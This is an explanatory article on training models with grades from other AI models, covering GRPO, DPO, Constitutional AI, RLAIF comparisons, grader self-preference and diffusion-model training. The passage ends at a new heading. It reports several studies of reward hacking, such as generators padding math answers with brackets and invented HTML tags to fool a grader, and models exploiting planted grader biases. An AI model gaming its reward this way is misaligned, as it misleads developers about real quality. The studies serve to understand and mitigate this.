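# Training AI Models on Content That Other AI Models Grade, and How Such Training Goes Wrong

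## How a model is trained on another model's grades

In training on AI feedback, one AI model produces an output, a second model grades it, and a training program uses the grade to adjust the first model. No person labels the individual outputs. Developers use the method to train chatbots, image generators, programs that write web pages, and robots. How well it works depends largely on how closely the grades match what the developers wanted, because the grades are the training program's only information about the goal.

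### One round of training

Suppose a developer wants an image generator to follow instructions more closely. The training program sends it the prompt "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door" and collects four pictures. A second model receives each picture with the prompt and an instruction to rate how well the two match, from 0 to 1. It returns 0.9 for picture A, 0.6 for pictures B and C, and 0.3 for picture D, in which the bicycle is green. The program then changes the generator's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it produces, so that pictures like A become slightly more likely and pictures like D slightly less likely. A single round changes very little, and the program then moves on to other prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training language models, describes runs of thousands or even millions of batches,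 with weight updates in between.

The *generator*, which many papers call the policy, is the model being trained. The *grader*, also called the judge, critic, verifier or reward model, is the model that scores or compares the generator's outputs. A *rollout* is one complete output, such as a picture, an essay or a robot's whole attempt at a task. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase. It can be the grade itself or a number calculated from the grade, such as an average over several criteria. Many graders are *vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text. A VLM can grade anything that a developer can turn into an image or a video, including a web page or a robot's movements.

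### What a developer can do with a grade

The simplest option is to keep the best outputs and discard the rest. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes this procedure, called rejection sampling, in five steps: take a prompt, generate several varied responses, rank them, select the top one or few, and fine-tune the model on the prompt and the selected response. Fine-tuning here means further training in which the model learns to reproduce examples. Successful versions have generated 10 to 30 or more responses per prompt, according to Lambert. Rejected responses are left out of the training set and have no other effect on the model.

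Preference pairs let training use bad outputs as well as good ones. The grader compares two outputs for the same prompt, and the program stores the better one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". One way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the generator's probability of producing the chosen output relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities often fall during training, but the rejected output's falls further.

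Another way is to train a separate reward model on the pairs and use it to score new outputs. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each output a hidden score and assumes that the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference between their scores (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises the chance to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, so a score has meaning only relative to other scores.

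A grade can also serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, as in the bicycle example. The generator produces new outputs as its weights change, and the grader scores those too. Lambert reports that this usually gives slightly better results than DPO, which many developers still choose because it is simpler to run. One drawback is that the new outputs can keep leading to new grading errors, while the errors in a fixed set of pairs stay the same.

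### Forms of grade

The bicycle grader gave an absolute score, which is a number for a single output judged on its own. The score doesn't have to come from a written answer. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used CLIP, a model that turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers. The reward was the similarity between an image of the current situation and a description of the task. More recent graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that they score one by one. Lambert gives an example in which the request is for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit and the rubric has ten items. The first item is whether the response includes exactly five artefacts. Some items are hard rules, and others are general principles of good writing.

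A model asked for a number may not use the scale consistently, so some developers ask a yes/no question instead and base the score on the probability of "yes". This probability is available because a language model assigns one to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it produces one. *SoliReward* (2025), which concerns graders for generated video, lists this method among the standard ways to get a score from a VLM. In *TOPReward* (2026), a VLM receives a video of a robot and a statement that the robot completes a certain task, and the reward comes from the probability of the token "True".

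Developers can also use the probability to correct a grader that approves too easily. In *VLAW* (2026), another robot-training method, a plain yes/no question produced many false positives, which are failed attempts graded as successes. The developers then counted an attempt as successful only if the probability of "yes" exceeded 0.8, and the false positives fell substantially. A stricter threshold can also reject attempts that succeeded, so the choice of 0.8 reflects a view about which mistake does more damage.

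In a pairwise choice, the grading model judges only which of two outputs is better. Lambert reproduces a well-known grading prompt that tells the model to compare two answers, explain its view briefly and finish with A, B or a tie. The prompt also tells the model to disregard the order and length of the answers, since both are known to sway language models. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns choices into a reward by comparing every picture in a group with every other and using each picture's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins. This takes extra computation, because four pictures make six pairs and sixteen make 120.

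### From grades to weight changes

The program still has to decide how strongly to reinforce each output. A popular method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts for the same prompt. It gives each rollout an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The program works out which change to the weights would make a rollout more likely, and multiplies that change by the advantage. A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. An advantage of zero has no effect. GRPO also limits the size of each update.

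The four bicycle pictures scored 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, so the mean is 0.6. The standard deviation is about 0.212 if the sum of squared differences from the mean is divided by the group size, as in *MIRL* (2026), a method for training VLMs. Picture A's advantage is therefore 0.3 / 0.212, or +1.41, and picture D's is −1.41. Pictures B and C scored exactly the mean, so their advantages are 0. Some software divides by one less than the group size, which would bring A's and D's advantages slightly closer to 0.

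Suppose the grader makes a mistake on picture C, which shows a red bicycle against a white wall with the words "blue door" painted on the wall. The picture deserves its 0.6, but the grader counts the lettering as a door and returns 1.0. The mean rises to 0.7 and the standard deviation to about 0.274.

| Picture | Correct score | Advantage | Score with the error | Advantage with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
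| A | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +0.73 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.37 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.10 |
| D | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.3 | −1.46 |

The flawed picture now gets the strongest reinforcement of the four. The error also affects pictures that the grader scored correctly. Picture A loses almost half of its advantage, and training now steers the generator away from picture B, which was neutral. If painted words keep earning high scores on other prompts, the generator will learn to paint words.

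Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the scores. If the grader had returned 0.72, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.70, the advantages would still have been +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, even though the differences might be only noise. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for a failure they saw in image generators, where scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. The pictures became oversaturated with one grader and unnaturally dark with another.

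Their remedy is to reward each picture by its win rate, the share of comparisons it wins against the others in its group. They argue that graders compare similar pictures more reliably than they score them. The gain has to come from that reliability, because small differences in quality still produce large updates. For example, four nearly identical pictures with a clear ranking have win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A comparison model that consistently favoured dark pictures would also pass that bias on through the win rates.

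Other researchers have proposed leaving out the division. Lambert points out that the generator would then learn less from a rare success on a hard problem. If only one answer in sixteen is correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, GRPO gives the correct answer an advantage of +3.87. Without the division, it would get +0.94. But if all sixteen answers are wrong and the grader passes one of them, that false positive also gets +3.87 with the division.

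### Reward hacking and the KL penalty

*Reward hacking* means raising the reward without achieving the goal it was meant to measure, or while harming that goal. It can happen because the reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in that does not fully match the real goal. Lambert distinguishes the problem from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A generator that hacks its reward may do very well on new examples, as long as the same grader scores them.

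Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the grade as a sum:

grade = true quality + grader's bias + noise

By their definition, hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stays level or falls. Nobody can observe the two terms separately in ordinary training, so the team built a setting where it could. One grader scored each answer against a rubric. A second checked for a planted feature, such as particular words or the model praising its own answer, and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found the feature. The team trained a small language model with GRPO on the combined score, using four features and two datasets.

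Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where the combined score kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. The hacking began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It tended to begin sooner when the planted feature happened to occur in good answers early in training, so that the generator learned the feature along with real skill.

The damage varied by bonus and by test. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bonus. Training with a bonus for certain words raised the score only to 44.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the hacked models lost almost nothing on Arena-Hard, a general test that another language model grades, and the team suspects that its grader had similar biases. This is a reason to want an independent check, a test whose results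 were not used in training and whose errors are unlikely to match the grader's. The experiment is limited because its measure of true quality is also a model's score, and because natural biases overlap in ways that a single planted one does not.

The most common safeguard is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Before training starts, the developer saves a frozen copy of the generator. During training, the program compares the probabilities that the current generator and the frozen copy give to each output. It assigns a large penalty to outputs that have become common but that the copy would almost never have produced, and either subtracts this penalty from the reward or builds it into the training objective. Liu and colleagues explain that without this restraint, a generator may drift far from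 its starting point and exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

In an experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small language model with access to the correct answers graded another model's answers to school mathematics problems from 1 to 5. Without any restraint on the training, the grades rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early. The model being trained had begun to fill its answers with brackets and invented HTML tags, which led the grader to score them too highly. A KL penalty prevented the worst of this, and the paper's own method, which penalises steep gradients during training, ended with better accuracy.

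The KL penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the output. It discourages a useful new skill in the same way as a trick that fools the grader, so if a developer sets it too high, the generator will barely improve. It also does little to stop a bad habit that the frozen copy already had, such as flattery, from getting worse, because a moderate increase in an already common behavior adds little to the penalty.

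### Constitutional AI

Language-model developers had already used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns from their choices. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic replaced part of that human work with a model's judgements. They wanted to train a chatbot to be harmless without asking people to label harmful answers. They wrote 16 principles, the "constitution" of the title.

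In the first stage, a chatbot answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, then used a principle to criticise and rewrite its answers. The team fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, this model produced two answers to each prompt, and a separate model chose between them in a multiple-choice question based on a randomly selected principle. One principle asked which answer a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The team recorded the probability of each option, because a label such as "70% A" worked much better than a flat choice. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning against it to produce the final chatbot.

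Crowdworkers tested the result by talking with the competing chatbots and choosing between their replies. They judged the new chatbot less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than chatbots trained on human feedback alone. The comparison somewhat favoured the new method, because the crowdworkers were instructed to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded dodging.

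Even this early system showed signs of reward hacking. When the team trained the chatbot for too long, it responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Anthropic has continued to use Constitutional AI and update the constitution. Lambert credits the paper with starting the wider field of reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

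### Why developers use model graders, and where people remain

The most obvious reason to use an AI model as the grader is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Using a model is also faster. If the goal of training changes, a developer can edit the grader's instructions and run the grading again instead of collecting new human labels.

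Model graders also extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no answer that a program can check. A program can compare the solution of an equation with the right number or run code against tests. No such test exists for a short story, the look of a web page or advice to a patient, but a model with a rubric can at least score them. In robotics, a vision-language model (VLM) can replace the reward formula that engineers would otherwise have to write by hand for each task.

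Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but more biased. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of examples, but a consistent bias pushes the generator in the same direction every time.

Developers often describe these loops as free of human annotation. People usually don't label the individual outputs in the training run, but they do shape the grader, in large part through its training data. Patel points out that a preference model that ranks answers automatically first needs a set of human-labelled comparisons. Constitutional AI used 182,831 comparisons that a model labelled for harmlessness and 135,296 that people labelled for helpfulness, and the chatbot that wrote the first answers had also learned from human feedback.

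Human judgement also enters through the grading prompt. Someone decides what the grader should look for, how much each criterion counts and what probability is high enough for a pass. When a model writes the rubric, a person has usually written the instructions for it. Bai and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and that a larger group of people should redevelop them.

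Human judgement also enters through the reference material a grader receives. Constitutional AI gave its grader hand-written examples of the labelling task before grading began. Such material can make grading more accurate, but relying on it alone is risky, because the mathematics grader had the correct answer to each problem and was still fooled by brackets and HTML tags.

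## Language models trained on a language model's judgements

Constitutional AI used human labels for helpfulness and model labels for harmlessness, so it could not show whether one kind of label works as well as the other. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) tested this by comparing RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The work dates from 2023 and its models are long out of date, but the comparison was on equal terms and people judged the results.

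### Human labels and model labels compared

The team trained chatbots for three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding a helpful conversation, and holding a harmless one. The generator was a very small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, and the grader was the large version. The grader was shown pairs of outputs, and the team recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the better one. For summaries and helpful conversation, the grader wrote out its reasoning first. To offset any effect of order, the team repeated each comparison with the outputs reversed and averaged the two results. They trained a reward model on these averaged probabilities, then used it to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. They trained another chatbot the same way, using human labels instead.

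People then compared both chatbots with a supervised baseline, the same small model before reinforcement learning. They preferred the summaries of the chatbot trained on model labels to the baseline's 71% of the time, and those of the chatbot trained on human labels 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the chatbots was statistically significant, and people were also about evenly split when they compared the two directly. On the harmless task, people rated 88% of replies harmless for the chatbot trained on model labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. The team estimated that model labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

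The human evaluators did not help produce the model's labels, so their evaluation was an independent check. Its main weakness is that both trained chatbots wrote longer answers than the baseline, and people may rate longer answers more highly. Both still beat the baseline after a statistical correction for length. On a further dataset, neither showed a meaningful gain after the team corrected for length.

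The chatbot trained on model labels also wrote a few summaries with run-on sentences and ended several with "How do I get over this?", a question that wasn't in the original post. The chatbot trained on human labels had a different fault, sometimes making up details such as the writer's age. A small blind test on 70 examples found no significant difference between the two in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

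The large grader agreed with human preferences on 78% of the summary pairs, about as often as people agree with each other (73–77%). The very small version agreed on only 62.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Training with this very small grader evidently still helped a generator of the same size, since people preferred the trained generator's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time.

Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the reward model. In this variant, the grader rates each new output from 1 to 10 during training, and the program averages the possible ratings by their probabilities:

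score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

A grader that gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3 therefore returns a score of 7.1. The program rescales the score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. With the very small grader, people preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time, and to those from the version with a reward model 60% of the time. The team suggests that the reward model did worse because it is only a copy of the grader's preferences, and because it goes out of date as training changes the generator, having learned from the generator's earlier outputs.

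For helpful conversation, the chatbot before training and its grader were the same checkpoint (the same saved set of weights), so no stronger model was involved. People preferred the version trained on those grades 66% of the time.

### Feedback or a better teacher

At about the same time, open chatbot projects were reporting large gains from AI feedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that many of these projects first trained the chatbot to imitate answers by GPT-3.5, then trained it on grades from GPT-4, a much stronger model. The gains might have come from the grading or simply from introducing a stronger model.

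The team trained a range of open models on a fixed set of prompts. In the usual procedure, each model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. GPT-4 then picked the better of two answers to each remaining prompt, and the model trained on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO). This improved on imitating GPT-3.5 alone, often by more than ten percentage points on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares each answer with one from an older chatbot. The team then dropped the grading and had the models imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. This simpler method matched or beat the usual procedure for every model. Models that had imitated GPT-4 from the start gained little or nothing from further training on its choices. The results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

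A small simulation suggests why. It had 100 possible answers, a teacher whose answers ranked around the 80th percentile and a student whose answers ranked around the 40th. When the student imitated the teacher, it ended up near the teacher's level. When it instead learned from comparisons of its own answers, it improved but stayed well below that level, because almost none of its answers were good enough to reinforce. The grader's labels were perfect, so better grading would not have helped.

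This explanation doesn't fit Lee and colleagues' same-checkpoint result, where there was no better teacher to imitate. One difference that could matter is that Sharma and colleagues trained on a fixed set of pairs, while Lee and colleagues kept grading new outputs as the generator improved, which gave it more chances to produce something worth reinforcing. But Lee and colleagues did not report a chatbot that imitated the large grader's own answers, so we can't tell from their main results whether imitation would have done as well. Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to work when the labels are accurate and the outputs being compared include very good ones. Imitation also requires a grader that can do the task itself, and a model can sometimes judge work that it couldn't produce.

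### A grader with the answer key

Grading should be easiest when the grader is given the correct answer. The mathematics grader that was fooled by brackets and invented HTML tags had been given it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, for that experiment. The grader was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with 1.5 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. For comparison, the researchers trained the same generators with a simple program that checked the final answer and its format. The table shows the percentage of test problems that each generator solved after training.

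| Training method | 0.5B generator, program checks | 0.5B generator, model grades | 1.5B generator, program checks | 1.5B generator, model grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 52.1 | 20.7 | 72.9 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 24.2 | 72.4 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 41.0 | 75.7 | 67.8 |

In the worst result, shown in the last column, the larger generator trained without restraint and went from solving over a third of the problems to solving almost none, even though its training grades were supposed to measure correctness. This result comes from a single run, whereas the figures for the smaller generator are averages of three runs.

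The repair, gradient regularization, rests on an idea about the shape of the reward. Imagine the reward as a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the generator's weights, and height is the average grade. A trick that depends on a peculiar string of brackets makes a narrow peak, because a slight change to the weights spoils the trick and the grade falls sharply. Solving problems correctly makes a broader hill, because many ways of writing a correct solution earn a good grade. Training normally climbs whatever is steepest. Gradient regularization subtracts a penalty for steepness:

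objective = average reward − γ × (size of the gradient)²

The gradient is the direction and steepness of the climb at the current weights, and γ sets the size of the penalty on steepness. To estimate the effect of the penalty, the program calculates the gradient, moves the weights slightly along it and calculates the gradient again. It can use the same rollouts both times, so the method adds little computing time. In one of the paper's other experiments, a weight update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the rollouts took over seven seconds.

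Unlike the KL penalty, this method doesn't keep the generator close to its starting point. That probably explains why it also did better than the penalty when a program checked the answers, where the penalty lowered the smaller generator's score by almost eight points. But the method only partly fixed the problem, because even with it, both generators did worse under the model grader than they did under the program with no restraint.

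The researchers also note that a reward can have a broad peak around bad outputs, in which case their method could make hacking worse. They saw no such case, but a grader's general bias toward long or polished answers might produce one, because many different outputs would satisfy it.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments from Meta, reports a related problem in programming. The researchers built a system that turns programming problems into practice conversations and keeps those of suitable difficulty, which it measures by running attempted solutions against tests. Training on these conversations raised a small model's score on a set of contest problems from 36.8% to 42.8%. When a language model compared the attempts with the correct answers instead of running them, the same training lowered the score to 28.0%. The language model only helped to select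 the exercises, but its mistakes were enough to leave the trained model worse at these problems than before training. When the same problems were presented over the course of a conversation, training on exercises selected with the language model's help raised the score from 23.0% to 34.4%, while training on exercises selected by running the attempts raised it to 43.2%.

### Graders that prefer model-written prose

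Prose can't be checked against an answer key, so training a model to write depends much more on the grader's taste. Li and colleagues tested that taste on published computer-science papers. They removed one section from each paper, such as the introduction or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A grader then compared the two versions in both orders and chose the one it preferred. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 served as writers and as graders.

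The graders preferred the model's section to the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the grader. The team then had GPT-5.6 produce instructions for writing a rubric for each paper. Under those rubrics, the model's section scored higher every time.

The rubrics were largely checklists of each paper's claims, methods and results. A model that summarizes the whole paper in its introduction meets many of the items, while an expert who deliberately leaves out details loses points. In early trials without a word limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the originals, and the extra length tended to raise their scores for the same reason.

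The experiment assumes that the published section is the better one, which is reasonable for papers chosen for their quality. Li and colleagues propose a fix that depends on the same assumption, called reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It is meant to reduce "AI slop", a common name for fluent but poor AI writing, without paying experts to label anything.

The method starts with instructions that tell a language model how to write a rubric. The program uses these instructions to write rubrics for a small set of papers, and a grader scores the human and model versions of each section. Another model then receives the current instructions, the average gap between human and model scores, and the examples where the model version scored higher. It proposes a revision that would widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". A length limit keeps the list of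 instructions from growing too long.

The team ran seven rounds of this on sections from eight papers and checked the results on five others. On those five, the human-written sections first scored 4.2 points below the model's, overtook them in the fourth round and led by at most 2.76 points. Most of the change came from the model's score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The revised rubrics rewarded sections for being selective, concise and focused on their particular purpose.

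A procedure like this could easily learn to detect human authorship instead of good writing. To check, the team applied the rubrics to papers of high, medium and low writing quality. Human writing outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points for the high-quality papers, 0.95 for the medium and 0.37 for the low. If the rubrics only detected human authorship, there would be no reason for the lead to shrink as writing quality fell, so they do seem to measure some aspects of quality.

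The learned rubrics still needed a capable grader. Qwen3.5-27B kept ranking a model's writing above the human original when it used the rubrics for stories and encyclopedia articles, but stronger graders did not.

### What training on the new rubrics achieved

The team used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, with a much larger Qwen model as the grader. After the first round of training, they learned a new set of rubrics aimed at the trained model's remaining weaknesses and trained again on both sets. They then learned a third set and used it only for testing. GPT-5.6 gave the final scores, on a scale where the human authors score 10.

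| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude 5.5 Opus | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |

The first round was close to a textbook case of reward hacking. The model's score rose above the human level on the training rubrics, fell by more than three points on the second set, and did not change on the third. The team designed the second set to expose this model's faults, so a low score was expected. But the untrained model had scored 10.4 on it, so training must have introduced those faults.

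After the second round, the model scored 9.6 on the third set of rubrics, which had played no part in its training, up from 8.4. This equals the score of Claude 5.5 Opus, a far more capable model in general. However, a score near 10 is weak evidence of expert writing, because eight of the ten models in the comparison outscored the human experts on the second set.

The method also raised the model's score for continuing published stories from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best other model scored 6.8. This evidence is weaker than the result for papers, because the test used the same kind of rubrics as the training and the other models had not trained on them. For sections of Wikipedia articles, the score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 reached 8.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the grader used in training. The trained model also had only a title and a heading to work from, so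 it may have known too little about the subject.

Simple counts showed changes in style that the story rubrics had missed. The trained model averaged 27 words per sentence, compared with 13 for the untrained model and 17 for the human writers. It also wrote about half as many paragraphs as the humans and used semicolons more than 1.5 times as often. Nothing in the original reward had discouraged long sentences. The team then multiplied the rubric score by a second score, from a program that measured how closely such features matched the human text. Average sentence length fell to about 20 words, and the paragraph and semicolon counts moved back towards the human figures, while the rubric score remained at 8.2.

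### The 38 human judgements

Meta first described this work in a blog post in September 2026. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced it with the words "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report, pointed out that the claim rested on 38 human judgements. In 18, the researchers compared sections written for their own papers and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times.

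Who the readers were is a bigger concern than the small numbers. If the readers had no preference, a split at least as lopsided as 16 to 2 would occur only about once in 760 tries, and 19 to 1 would be much rarer. But the readers had designed the method and knew what it rewards. Although they did not know which model had written which text, they could have recognised the trained model's sections by their tighter focus, or liked that focus for the same reasons that led them to build the rubrics. They did at least have real expertise, because the texts were about their own paper.

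The comparison was also narrow, because both texts came from versions of the same model. The judgements show that the researchers thought training improved the writing, but not whether readers would rank the trained model near human experts or above Claude, as the rubric scores suggest. The October paper is more cautious than the announcement and calls the human evaluations small and preliminary.

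### Self-preference and preference leakage

In Meta's first test, the team also had each model grade the other's writing, so the graders were not just favouring their own work. But many graders do have this bias, which researchers call self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as a grader's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models.

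Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early studies for failing to distinguish bias from correct judgement. Later studies used other models to estimate the true quality of each answer, but the paper argues that even these studies don't separate harmful self-preference from the legitimate kind, in which the grader's own answer is better.

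*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing how different graders rank the same answer. Eight models answered medical questions, and each then ranked all eight answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. The order of the answers, the medical specialty and explicit knowledge of which model wrote each answer did not explain the effect. Every model showed the bias, including those whose answers ranked among the worst, so it probably doesn't arise only because strong models recognize merits in their own answers that weaker graders miss.

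Vision-language models also favour their own outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found this bias to some degree in every model tested. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own image caption a perfect score, while most other graders scored it below their average. GPT-4o's bias was relatively low.

The bias may extend to models related to the grader. In that study, Qwen models graded other Qwen models' writing in twelve pairings, and the grader favoured the related model in nine of them. This is suggestive but not strong evidence, since twelve coin tosses give nine or more heads about 7% of the time. *Preference Leakage* (2025) gave its name to the wider problem of graders favouring related models. Two models can be related because they belong to the same family or because one was trained on text the other wrote.

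Preference leakage complicates the experiment by Sharma and colleagues. They deliberately used GPT-4 for both the training grades and the final test, expecting this to help the method that learned from grades. But the models that imitated GPT-4 did well on the test, and some of their advantage may have come from sounding like the grader. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on grades from another Qwen model, but they used GPT-5.6 for the final scores, which guards against a family preference. GPT-5.6 did give its own Wikipedia sections the highest score of any model, though it ranked several other models above itself for papers and stories.

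The effect of self-preference depends on how the grades are used. In a ranking of different models, a half-point bonus for the grader's own work can decide the winner. In GRPO, all the rollouts in a group come from the same generator, so an equal bonus for each disappears when the program subtracts the group's mean. The bonus does harm when it varies between rollouts. If a grader gives higher grades to text that resembles its own, the rollouts that resemble it most get the largest advantages, and training gradually moves the generator towards the grader's style.

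Judging research is one of the harder tasks for a grader. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research in 92 pairs. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Lee and colleagues' smallest grader was hardly more accurate than the best model in *TASTE*, at 62.7%, but its labels still improved a chatbot's summaries. So low accuracy doesn't by itself rule out training on a model's grades, provided that the errors are mostly random.

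There is some evidence that language models are not reliable judges of research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Training on such preferences would most strongly reinforce work that resembles what models already produce.

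## An image generator graded by a captioning model

Teaching an image generator to follow its prompts more closely used to require large numbers of human ratings. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, May 2023) replaced the human raters with LLaVA, an open vision-language model. Newer models have since overtaken the generator it used, Stable Diffusion v1.4, but the experiment is still one of the clearest examples of how this kind of grading helps and how it fails.

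### Treating each denoising step as an action

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise. In its original training, developers added random noise to real pictures and the model learned to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes some of the noise at each step, guided by the prompt. Black and colleagues used 50 steps.

Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more likely, so it requires computing how an output's probability depends on the model's weights. This is easy for a language model, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a finished picture is impractical to compute, because countless sequences of noisy images could have led to it. Black and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate action, a method they called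 denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

At each step, the generator estimates the next image and the program adds a little fresh noise to the estimate. The next image is therefore a random draw from a normal distribution, or bell curve:

p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = Normal(mean μ(xₜ, t, c), variance σₜ²)

Here xₜ is the noisy image with t steps to go, c is the prompt, μ is the generator's estimate and σₜ² is the variance of the added noise, which is fixed in advance. The formula for a normal distribution gives the exact probability density of each draw. The program can then work out how to change the weights:

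gradient = E[ r(x₀, c) × Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

The finished picture is x₀, and r(x₀, c) is its reward. The term ∇ log p is the change to the weights that would most quickly raise the log-probability of the step the generator took. Σₜ adds up these changes over all the steps, and E averages over many pictures, here 256 per round. Common outputs turn up more often in the sample, and the logarithm keeps them from getting extra reinforcement for that reason alone.

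For example, at one step the generator might estimate a pixel's brightness as 0.50, and the added noise might bring it to 0.53. If the finished picture gets an above-average reward, the program changes the weights so that the next estimate in the same situation is slightly closer to 0.53. A below-average reward moves the estimate away from 0.53.

Every step receives the same reward because the grade comes only at the end and doesn't show which steps helped. Training therefore reinforces some harmful steps in pictures that received high grades. Over thousands of pictures, these errors tend to cancel out because harmful steps occur more often in pictures with low grades.

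The better of DDPO's two versions uses each batch of pictures for several updates. The generator's weights change after the first update, so the program multiplies each step's term by the ratio of the step's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that made the pictures. It also limits how much this ratio can influence an update.

The team compared DDPO with a simpler method that retrains the generator on its own pictures and gives more weight to those with high rewards. One variant kept only the top tenth, much like rejection sampling. DDPO earned higher rewards on all three tasks in the comparison, possibly in part because it collected new pictures much more often, every 256 instead of every 10,000. Making the simpler method collect pictures more often improved it only up to a point, and it never caught up.

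Those three tasks did not use LLaVA. Two rewarded file size after JPEG compression, one favouring small files and the other large ones. The third used the LAION aesthetics predictor, a scorer trained on 176,000 human ratings, and training on its scores turned naturalistic animals into stylised line drawings. In a footnote to the blog post *Training diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2023), Black writes that the aesthetic scorer turned out to be "not exactly… correct" because of a technical problem involving number formats. The line drawings may therefore be partly due to a software fault, as well as to the raters' taste.

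### Grading a picture by its caption

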